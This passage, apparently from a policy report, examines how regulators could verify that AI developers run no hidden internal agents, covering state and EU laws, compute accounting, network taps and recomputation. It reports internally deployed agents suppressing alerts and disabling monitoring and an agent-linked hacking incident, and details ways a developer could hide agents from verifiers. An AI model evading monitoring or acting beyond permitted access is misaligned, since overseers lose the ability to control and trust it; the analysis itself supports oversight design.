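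The declaration should also cover subsidiaries and contractors. Otherwise, a developer could license its model to a small company, let that company run the agents, and buy the resulting bug fixes.

### What four laws require

Three American states have passed closely related laws for the largest developers, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act and a Code of Practice that companies can sign.

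| Law | Who must report | What they report about internal use | To whom, and when | Who may check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services; every three months, and within 15 days of discovering an incident | No right of inspection; the Attorney General can sue |
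| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same developers, if they develop, deploy or operate a model in New York | Nearly the same as California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; every three months, and within 72 hours for incidents | No independent check |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same developers | Nearly the same as California | State emergency management agency; every three months, and within 72 hours for incidents | An outside auditor, yearly from 2028 |
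| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | A safety framework; serious incidents; detailed reports on models that count as on the market | European Commission's AI Office; mainly when something changes | The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to summarize "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, where a catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company running 30,000 agents would have to report its conclusions about disasters on that scale, but not the number of agents. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the state in writing. The Office of Emergency Services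 must review incident reports, but the act doesn't require it to review the summaries or let it demand the assessments behind them.

Incident reports would not fill this gap. Most of the incidents that the California Legislature defined involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that fixes forty bugs overnight as instructed would never appear in such a report. Even the break-in at Hugging Face might not qualify.

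An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). A provision that survived may help a verifier a little. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify that the law covers a particular company.

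MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed amendments to the RAISE Act in March that added reporting and registration duties and created the new office to handle them. In an analysis of internal deployment that covers the period up to January 2026, Kwon and Casper found New York's provisions on internal use almost identical to California's. The main addition is a disclosure statement that large developers must file before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and must renew every two years. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

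Illinois went further in July by requiring a yearly independent audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the notable difference from the California and New York laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

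The developer can also make the auditor read everything on its premises and forbid notes or copies, which makes it much harder to compare a long list of accounts with a month of computing records. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's requirements on safety frameworks, public reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor doing this properly would almost certainly learn that the company ran agents, and roughly what for. But the audit report would have to mention the agents only if they affected compliance, and the copies that the developer publishes and sends to the state may be redacted.

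### The European rules

Whether the EU rules cover internal use depends more on interpretation. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment in the EU. Its rules on general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, but one recital treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. On this reading, the act covers most models that a company uses internally for real work. It exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this exemption would protect a developer using AI to speed up work on its commercial models. They also note that nobody has yet tested these boundaries.

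The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a developer to report that an AI tool has become an agent. Signatories must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools. Letting a chat assistant edit files and run commands is a change of that kind. But the provider decides which changes are material. Kwon and Casper also expect that, for models that stay inside the company, regulators will mostly receive the safety framework, which describes the company's processes only at a high level.

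The Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation would show what the model can do, but not how the developer's staff had used it.

### Have later laws closed the three gaps?

Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight. The scope of the rules is unclear, companies assess their systems at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information to know what to look for. Since January 2026, the states have narrowed the third gap but done little about the other two.

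The California and New York laws require developers to review their safety measures before using a model "extensively internally", but do not define "extensively". Illinois copied the phrase without defining it. The missing definition matters less for the three-monthly summaries, which cover any assessment of risk from internal use, however light. The training-compute threshold may matter more, because a small model that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train could still fix bugs all night, and none of the three state laws would require the developer to report on it.

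The timing gap remains. In an example from Kwon and Casper, a developer assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little and connects new tools to it every day in February. Each change looks minor, so nothing has to be reported until the next summary, by which time the system may be very different. Under a tool-only rule, a single change could be enough to turn a tool into an agent. An engineer could switch off the approval setting, run the assistant as an agent for a month and switch the setting back on before the next summary was due. The Illinois auditor might notice this months later if the company had kept the records. To close the gap, the company would have to update its declaration whenever a model's permissions changed, which it could largely automate.

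Kwon and Casper suggest basing obligations on what a system does, or on a mechanical measure such as the total computing power used to run it. A mechanical threshold is easier to verify but may not correspond to the risk, and under a tool-only rule it would miss small-scale use of agents.

The information gap is circular. Regulators often can't demand information until they have shown that the law covers a company or a system, and they need the information to show that. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by two senators in September 2025, has this problem. According to Kwon and Casper, it would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and even model weights, which is more than any state can demand. But the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would also apply only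 once the model left the developer's custody.

Registration in New York and Illinois partly solves this because the state learns which companies to ask, though not what those companies run. Illinois requires a developer to disclose its business names, the addresses of its headquarters and Illinois offices, its major owners and three contact people. A verifier wouldn't learn from these disclosures where the developer's chips are.

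Two California bills from 2025 would have increased the supply of outside checkers but done little to expand what they could check. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given some legal protection to developers that took part. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. A certifier could have asked for a list of internal agents as a condition of certification, but certification would have been voluntary, so a developer that wanted to hide its agents could have chosen not to seek it.

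### Reporting a risk and proving an absence

Suppose one developer runs 30,000 agents and has concluded, after careful study, that they are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A second developer runs none and has reached the same conclusion about its chat assistants. Both could tell California in a summary that the risk from internal use is low, and both would be complying with the law. An official who read the two summaries might not know which developer had the agents.

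Even perfect enforcement of current laws would not show that a developer was obeying a tool-only rule. A risk report describes what the developer admits to doing. To check a claim that the developer runs no agents, someone would have to look across all the company's computers for activity left out of its reports. No law found so far requires a developer to make that claim or lets anyone test it.

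A developer could provide part of this voluntarily. California makes large developers publish a safety framework and fines them if they don't follow it, and Illinois will do the same from 2028. If a developer wrote in its framework that it would run no autonomous agents internally, as a way of reducing catastrophic risk, the promise would become enforceable. In Illinois, the yearly auditor would also have to consider whether the developer had kept it.

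The arrangement would be weak, though. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could start running agents and tell the public a month later. The penalties are also small, since California caps fines at $1 million per violation. At October's rate, that would pay for about six weeks of agent computing by one of OpenAI's heavier users.

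### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Governments can also force a company to answer questions when they suspect it of breaking a more general law. California tried this after the Hugging Face attack. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month. On November 16 he sued the company under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws.

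Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). His office says the figure comes from OpenAI's own admissions that it lost control of agents during testing, and complains that the company hasn't answered detailed questions about them.

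For a verifier, the most useful part of the case is how little the subpoena had produced. In its complaint, which The Vanguard USA quotes via CyberScoop, the state describes receiving "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's lack of transparency has left the full extent of the violations unknown, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the state's claims, and OpenAI says that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and will keep working constructively with Bonta's office. But if the state's account is even roughly right, a large state with subpoena power and a known incident to ask about had learned little in two months beyond what was already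 public.

The lawsuit could reveal much more than the subpoena did. If it goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish the company for refusing. Some of this evidence would concern ordinary internal use as well as testing. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. To pursue this, the state would need to know what those agents were doing and who was watching them. But the court might seal the answers as trade secrets, and a settlement could end the questioning early.

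Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, and is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. Such an order could require the company to keep records of agent activity, which would be useful to a verifier, but it would apply only to OpenAI.

In September, Reuters reported in "FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI" (2026) that an official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Under Section 6(b) of its founding act, the FTC can order companies to answer written questions about their business without first accusing them of anything. It could therefore ask every leading developer how many agents it runs, on which computers and with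 what permissions. No state law requires developers to report this information. The answers would amount to a first declaration, but they would describe only one moment, and the FTC normally keeps such material confidential. The FTC would also have to connect its questions to its own responsibilities, because running agents internally is legal.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's "Robust Internal Control" (2026) describes the accord as legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

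An auditor working under the accord could see internal agents well before the first Illinois audit in 2028. How much the public learned would depend on the company's instructions to the auditor and on whether the company published the results. A developer that already runs agents openly has little reason to keep the auditor away from them. But under a tool-only rule, a developer hiding agents could limit the audit to released products or end it, and no one could take it to court for doing so.

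### What a right to check would have to add

A tool-only law would need to give the verifier powers it can use before any accident or suspicion. The verifier should be able to enter computing sites, demand the records behind any entry in the declaration and choose which entries to test. Refusal should be a breach in itself, with a heavier penalty than the developer would face for admitting to the agents. Otherwise, a developer could answer requests with blog posts and redacted emails until the logs it wanted to withhold expired.

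California already requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years. A tool-only law could extend that duty to logs and account records, perhaps for a shorter time because of their size. Illinois charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. A state could use similar fees to pay for inspectors, so that developers would fund the inspections without choosing the inspectors.

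## Accounting for the developer's compute

A complete declaration would account for everything a developer's chips were doing. A verifier can check this without reading any code by counting the chips, working out how much chip time the declared work needed, and subtracting that from the chip time available. This method is called compute accounting, and the unexplained capacity is called the residual.

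Chips are easier to account for than most things an AI developer uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that high-end chips have fairly few uses besides AI and take up a lot of space, whereas training data and algorithms fit on a disk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a data center that keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets outsiders check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. They had in mind large training runs, which need a great many chips, but agents may need very few.

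### The balance

The verifier picks a period, such as a month, and measures everything in chip-hours, meaning one chip available for one hour. The residual R is then:

R = C − (T + E + S + I + X + D)

C is the developer's capacity, the number of chips times the hours in the period. T is training of models for release, and E is experiments, including models the developer never releases. S is service to customers, I is declared internal use, X is exempt uses, and D is downtime.

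A developer with 500,000 chips has 360 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The account is easier to follow if it gives the average number of chips each use occupies instead of chip-hours. The figures below are hypothetical, but the roughly equal split between customers and research follows Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Term | Chips occupied, on average | Assumed error |
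|---|---|---|
| Capacity (C) | 500,000 | Close to zero |
| Training (T) | 45,000 | ±900 |
| Experiments (E) | 180,000 | ±9,000 |
| Customers (S) | 230,000 | ±4,600 |
| Declared internal use (I) | 12,000 | ±600 |
| Exempt uses (X) | 5,000 | ±250 |
| Downtime (D) | 25,000 | ±2,500 |
| Residual (R) | 3,000 | ±10,500 or ±17,850 |

Three thousand unexplained chips are well within the margin of error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the unexplained total is uncertain by about 10,500 chips, or 2 percent of the fleet. But a developer with agents to hide would bias every estimate in the same direction, and the errors would then add up to 17,850 chips. The true unexplained use could be anything from zero to nearly 21,000 chips.

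### Where the errors come from

Capacity is the most reliable figure, provided that inspectors can enter the buildings and count the chips. Because chips differ in speed, the verifier has to count each type separately or convert them all to a common unit, and the conversion depends on the workload.

Downtime is harder to verify. Chips break, wait for repairs, and sit idle while data arrives or other chips finish. A developer could report a working server as broken, though an electricity meter would reveal this. It could also run agents on the spare capacity of servers reported as busy. Customer demand falls at night, and one server answers many requests at once, so it could process an agent's requests alongside customers' requests without occupying another chip. To catch this, the verifier would have to calculate the compute used for customers from the requests they made, not from the number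 of servers set aside for them.

The largest errors come from estimating utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that goes into useful work. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. Large training runs commonly reach about 50 percent. Suppose the verifier assumes 50 percent but an honest developer manages only 40. The declared work will then explain only four-fifths of the chips' running time. In the imaginary account, 45,000 of the 225,000 chips used for training and experiments would be unexplained, even though the developer ran no agents.

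If the verifier underestimates the developer's chip utilization, the developer can hide agents. Suppose the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization but the developer has secretly reached 55 percent. A job credited with 100,000 chips then needs only about 91,000, and the developer could run agents on the other 9,000 without creating a discrepancy in the accounts.

Duplicated work also complicates the accounting. During training, chips often recompute an intermediate result because doing so is faster than fetching it from memory, so they perform more operations than the model strictly requires. The verifier has to decide how much repetition to accept. A dishonest developer could claim to have run a job twice when it ran it once, or pad its declared code with calculations that the chips never did. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-identical declarations and screening code for pointless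 steps. They expect padding to be harder to catch than false claims of repeated jobs.

Some of the work may not be AI, since the same chips can also run programs such as physics simulations. A verifier who understands only AI jobs would have to trust the developer's description of this other work or ask the developer to move it to ordinary processors.

### Power meters and other sensors

No simple measurement shows how much computing a chip has done. Baker and colleagues propose three ways to estimate it from outside the chip.

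In the simplest, the verifier puts electricity meters on the equipment that feeds power to each server and counts the hours in which the chips were active. It then credits the developer with the time that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

The verifier assumes high utilization so that a developer can't gain hidden capacity by being unexpectedly efficient. Honest developers that fall short of that level then appear to be hiding capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best efficiency achievable in practice and helping less efficient developers reach it. Some developers would have good reasons not to reach it. For example, a service that has to answer customers quickly may use more chips for the same amount of text.

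The second method estimates the number of operations from the chips' power draw. The verifier multiplies the power draw at each moment by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, and adds up the results over the month. But that efficiency changes with the chip's temperature and speed, the type of arithmetic, and the amount of data moving in and out of memory. Baker and colleagues note that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model, throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. On a fleet of 500,000 chips, a verifier who ignored such a variation could be wrong by the output of 5,000 to 10,000 chips.

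The same power reading can also fit more than one job. In an example from their paper, one server could do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and a second could do 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer could declare the 100-unit job on each server while actually running the 200-unit jobs, which would hide half the work. To prevent this, a verifier would reject any account that assigns jobs to servers so inefficiently.

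The third method identifies a job by how its power draw and data traffic rise and fall, a pattern that differs for every job. The verifier runs the declared job on its own similar chips, records the pattern, and counts the hours in which the developer's chips match it. This could expose a developer that had found a faster training method, since the pattern would probably change. The developer might still be able to finish the job in fewer hours while preserving its pattern, but nobody knows how difficult that would be.

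The verifier can combine these methods, except that the first and second conflict when applied to training. The first assumes that the developer wastes nothing and the second assumes that it never recomputes anything, but an efficient training run can't meet both conditions. Running a finished model normally involves no recomputation, so the conflict disappears. Agents mostly use compute this way, so the second method suits them better than it suits training.

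A few ordinary power meters can measure a whole data center, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, networking and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately would avoid this but might mean redesigning thousands of servers. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators.

A small number of chips would barely change the reading on a building's power meter. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, based on OpenAI's power figures and Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet's size. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would draw around 545 megawatts, and 2,400 of them would account for 2.6 megawatts.

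All three methods still need work. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and expect that developers could evade the hardware-based checks until much more research is done. Their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed.

### How developers divide their compute

Outsiders have only rough estimates of a developer's total compute. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s (90 percent confidence interval: 1.25 million to 2.19 million) and Anthropic had 1.19 million (842,000 to 1.72 million). The compute used by every agent ever run at Anthropic could fit within that uncertainty. Public estimates can show whether a developer's declared total is plausible, but a verifier needs an actual count of the chips.

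The split of computing between research and customers is a little clearer. Press reports put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing for research and training at $4.1 billion, and Epoch AI inferred that it spent another $2.7 billion on serving customers, a split of about 60 to 40. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two that year, after devoting the larger share to research in 2024.

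*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that developers use most of the research share to try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. This work is harder to account for than a final training run, which is a single enormous job, planned long in advance and fairly easy to check. Experiments are numerous and messy, and engineers abandon many of them halfway.

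None of these estimates shows how much computing goes to AI that employees use internally. Chan and colleagues propose that companies track this with a breakdown of computing by stage of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and service to customers. They read a shift toward internal use, especially relative to customer use, as a possible sign that AI is doing more of the research. The comparison with customer use helps because both grow as a company grows. They think developers could produce the figures fairly easily, since they already track computing closely to control costs.

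The breakdown would give the verifier several terms of the balance from records that the developer keeps for its own purposes. But the verifier would need figures for that specific developer, which Chan and colleagues consider highly sensitive. They suggest that governments might collect such data confidentially and combine them into industry-wide totals, but those totals couldn't be used to check one company. Developers may also categorize the same job differently, and a more efficient model can do the same work with less internal computing.

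Chan and colleagues' second metric is the capital share, the percentage of a developer's research spending that goes to computing. The share should rise as AI replaces people's work. But it also rises when a developer starts a larger training run or when chips become more expensive, so they recommend reading it together with the breakdown of computing.

The capital share is far too insensitive to detect hidden agents. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. If everything it didn't spend on computing went to research, its capital share was around 59 percent. Renting 2,400 more chips all year, at $2 an hour each, would have cost $42 million and raised the share by about 0.2 percentage points.

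### How many chips would 30,000 agents need?

Suppose a developer secretly runs 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had on its main internal platform in August, and each writes an average of 50 tokens (word fragments) a second. Together, they write 1.5 million tokens a second. If a server with eight chips can produce 5,000 to 20,000 tokens a second across all its users, the agents need 75 to 300 servers, or 600 to 2,400 chips. That is 0.12 to 0.48 percent of a fleet of 500,000 chips.

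An accounting error of 2 percent amounts to 10,000 chips, between four and seventeen times as many as the agents need. To detect the agents, the verifier would have to account for all of the developer's compute to within a few tenths of a percent.

The speed of the servers is an assumption, because developers rarely publish the size of their internal models. A calculation by Baker and colleagues about the cost of storing data gives a rough ceiling. Their figures for a model with 70 billion parameters, running on an H100 at its theoretical maximum, imply about 14,000 tokens a second per chip, or 113,000 per server. The speeds assumed here are 4 to 18 percent of that ceiling, well within the utilization they report. The 30,000 agents would fit on about 120 chips at 90 percent utilization and would need about 10,600 at 1 percent. A larger model would need more chips in either case.

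The answer also depends on what the agents are doing.

| Assumption | Chips needed | Share of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600–2,400 | 0.12–0.48% |
| Agents often wait for tests, and average 10 tokens a second | 120–480 | 0.02–0.10% |
| Long contexts cut each server's output to a tenth | 6,000–24,000 | 1.2–4.8% |
| Starting point, plus experiments on eight chips for an hour a day per agent | 10,600–12,400 | 2.1–2.5% |
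| A team with only 100 agents, on the slower servers | 8 | 0.002% |

An agent that has been working all night has a long history, including files it has read and errors it has seen. The server has to hold that history in memory, so it can serve fewer agents at once. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) reports that agent workloads vary substantially in how much memory they need relative to computation, depending on the task and the model. Any single estimate of how many agents a chip can run will therefore not stay accurate for long. Epoch AI's forecast of how many users the newest chips could serve likewise treats three types of request separately.

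The experiments that agents run can use more compute than the agents themselves. An agent that only edits code uses little, but one that trains a small model to test an idea may occupy a whole server. In the table, an hour of such training a day takes more chips than the agents' own inference. The developer could declare these jobs as ordinary experiments, which would be accurate except for who started them.

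Two real-world figures suggest that the starting range may be too low. At October's rate of $2,400 a day for OpenAI's median researcher, the agents of a thousand researchers would cost $2.4 million a day, enough to rent 50,000 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. That rate is based on list prices, which include a profit, so the real number of H100s is smaller, but even 5,000 would be twice the top of the starting range. Activant Capital, an investment firm, reports that Meta's employees used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 28 million a second. That is nearly twenty times what the imaginary agents write, though the total probably includes text that the models read, which takes much less computing than writing.

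AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which is older and uses a different method, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million AI researchers on 6 percent of its compute. At that ratio, 30,000 would need 0.18 percent, which is within the starting range. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the forecast assumed much faster agents, specialized chips and big gains in efficiency.

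If agents need as much computing as OpenAI's bills suggest, a large deployment might show up in an account of the developer's compute. It is safer for a verifier to plan around the lower estimates, because a developer trying to hide its agents would use small, efficient models and keep their contexts short.

Accounting can still limit how many agents the developer could be running secretly. With a 2 percent error and the starting assumptions, the hidden chips could run at most 125,000 to 500,000 agents, which is too many to reassure most people.

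Compute accounting is much better at detecting training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, takes about 28 million chip-hours at half the top speed that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100. That is nearly 8 percent of the fleet's chip-hours for a month. To hide the run within a 2 percent error, a developer would have to spread it over about four months.

Watching for longer would average out random errors, but it wouldn't correct a wrong assumption about efficiency. Checking each building separately would help if the agents were all in one place, because a 2 percent error in a building with 5,000 chips could hide only 100 of the 2,400 chips the agents use. But a developer with a hundred such buildings could spread the agents across them, using 24 chips in each.

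### Agents inside a correct total

Even if the residual is zero and every estimate is right, the developer could still be running agents. The account shows how much work the chips did, not whether a person approved each step, and generating the same text takes the same chip-hours either way. If the developer declares the agents' compute under another name, subtracting the declared compute removes it from the residual.

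In the imaginary account, declared internal use occupies 12,000 chips. If 2,400 of these were running agents, the developer would have overstated its lawful internal use by a quarter. It could also hide agents under training, which already includes models that practice tasks by trial and error, or under customer use, if an employee ran them through an ordinary customer account.

The internal term is much larger than engineers' direct use would require. On the starting assumptions, 5,000 engineers each receiving 50 tokens a second without a break would need only 100 to 400 chips, so most of the 12,000 must be doing something else. That could be lawful work, such as labeling documents for training or screening the output of other models, and a tool may also think at length before giving a short answer. A verifier should still ask for the use by people at keyboards as a separate figure and compare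 it with the number of staff, because thousands of tokens a second per engineer would be more than anyone could read.

A developer that knows about this test would declare its agents' work as document labeling. To tell the two apart, the verifier has to check what the chips were doing, for example by recording the data passing between them with network taps or by rerunning samples of the declared work.

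### Capacity missing from the declaration

The calculations so far cover only the chips the verifier knows about. Power meters in known data centers can't help find hidden ones, and Baker and colleagues treat that search as a separate task.

The usual way to get more chips is to rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Plenty more is available. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. At $2 an hour each, renting 600 to 2,400 H100s for a month would cost about $0.9 million to $3.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so even the larger amount would be about a thousandth of its monthly spending.

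Cloud companies also keep records of the compute they rent out. A verifier with access to their invoices could compare them with the developer's declaration, and neither the developer nor a cloud company could change both sets of records alone. Scher suggests that governments could use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals. This would work well for rentals in the developer's own name but poorly for those an affiliate or cooperating contractor paid for.

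Even honest companies might disagree about which of them should account for a chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses the servers on which cloud companies offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. The developer earns money from these servers but may be unable to use them for anything else. Anthropic pays for this capacity, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not. Developers also rent chips to each other, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google. The law should require exactly one company to count each chip in its account, and the other company involved to file a matching entry. Otherwise, both could omit the chip and claim that the other was responsible for it.

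A developer could also run its agents on another company's model and pay by the token. Its own chips would do none of the work, so the residual would not change. The seller would see a large customer but might not know that the customer was running the model in a loop. Meta's employees tracked their token use on a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which suggests that developers use one another's models on a large scale. Invoices would reveal such purchases, so the declaration should list outside models as well as outside chips.

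The smallest clusters are the hardest to find. Scher's warning about small experiments is based on *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the first big stage of training a model, and used the papers that introduced them to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half needed no more than eight H100s. One of these was the transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, which its inventors developed on a single machine with eight older chips.

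On the slower servers in the calculation above, eight chips could run 100 agents, and another eight could run the kind of experiments Barnett counted. A very large model might need more chips to fit in memory. Even so, the whole operation could use fewer chips than a university department owns. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much compute research takes. They cover only published experiments and leave out failures, later tests at larger scale, and the leading companies' unpublished work. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully. The amount of hardware used to develop an innovation has also been growing by a factor of 2.1 a year, and Barnett calculates that the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if the trend continued. Scher adds that many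 ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A developer whose hidden agents had found something promising would probably want to test it on its main clusters, where the verifier could see the test and ask where the idea had come from.

Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult problem for any ban on AI research. They could run both the experiments and the models that design them, and once models can do the research alone, a secret project would no longer need scarce human experts. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for the buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and the supply chain is narrow. Tracking has a poor record so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls.

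Scher is mostly worried about governments, which can hide a building and silence the people in it. A company under a domestic law would find that harder, since it would have to hide the chips, the power use and the spending from suppliers, auditors and its own staff. It could more realistically hide agents on a few rented servers or run them through a contract for someone else's model. Compute accounting would miss both, and the verifier would have to rely on invoices or on an employee who knew about them.

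## Checking what the declared chips are running

A developer can account for every chip and still pass its agents off as lawful work, so the verifier has to check individual jobs. A network tap would record the data passing between computers, or fingerprints of it. The verifier would then use recomputation, rerunning a sample of the declared work on trusted machines to see whether the outputs match.

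Together, these methods could show fairly convincingly which models the declared chips run. They are much worse at showing that nobody uses those models as agents, because the software that makes a model an agent can run on a different computer.

### Following one request

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that could be added to existing data centers. Cankaya designed the system for rival states that distrust each other's hardware, and published the paper as a draft for other researchers to criticize. Nobody has built the whole system, but the paper describes it in enough detail to trace a single request through it.

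Suppose an engineer asks her coding model why a test fails. Her question travels over optical fiber to a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips, and the answer comes back the same way. The verifier has tapped the fiber, which is the pod's only connection to the outside.

The tap runs the data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the question would completely change the hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the question. The tap sends the verifier only the hashes. The tap can't detect where her question begins or ends, and it hashes everything else on the fiber, including file transfers and other people's requests.

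The developer keeps the original data but can't later substitute a more innocent question, because the hashes wouldn't match. It also writes a manifest, an index of what each run of hashes represents, such as a coding model's reply to a numbered request, but the verifier still doesn't know what the engineer asked.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and hers are among them. The developer must send the original data, along with the model and settings it says it used, to a small isolated cluster inside its own data center. The developer, the verifier and a third party each supply one of the cluster's computing systems. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reruns the question on the model and compares the new answer with the recorded one. The chips that rerun the question never receive the recorded answer, so they can't copy it. The systems then screen the content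 for forbidden uses. If all three agree, the cluster releases a very short result, possibly just the list of hashes that passed.

If the developer can't produce data that matches the hashes, it has failed the check. If rerunning the job gives a different answer, the developer may have lied about the model or the job, but a technical fault could also be the cause, so someone has to investigate. If the three systems disagree, the cluster releases nothing, and someone has to investigate that too.

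### A tap that neither side has to trust

The developer will worry that the verifier's tap leaks secrets, and the verifier will worry that the developer can sneak data past it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published at Oxford by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), proposes a device that addresses both concerns.

An optical splitter, which at its simplest is two glass fibers fused together, gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer computes the same hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. To stop the developer from hiding messages in the timing of data packets or in the arbitrary numbers in their headers, the device evens out the timing and replaces the numbers with random ones. The two sides generate these numbers jointly so that neither controls them.

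The German stock exchange already uses similar equipment to tap its own network and to record and timestamp traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price. Optical taps on the much busier links inside the building would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

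The cheapest place for a tap, the edge of the data center, may be the wrong one for checking a tool-only rule. The Oxford paper places its device there and focuses on traffic that serves outside customers. If the developer stored its code in the same building, an agent could read and fix that code without sending anything past the tap. Taps around each pod, which Cankaya's system overview allows, would capture this traffic. Verifiers would also need guards and sensors to make sure that no data left the pod by another route, such as a hidden cable or a radio signal.

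A perfect tap would make it hard to get a secret job's results out, but it wouldn't stop the job from running, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. For hidden agents, limiting access to the results is nearly as good as stopping the job, since bug fixes are useless if nobody can retrieve them.

### How many requests to check

The verifier only has to rerun a small sample. If a share *p* of all requests breaks the rule and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

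P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The formula doesn't include the size of the fleet. The table applies the formula to hidden agents on a hypothetical fleet of 500,000 chips, assuming the agents' share of requests equals their share of chips.

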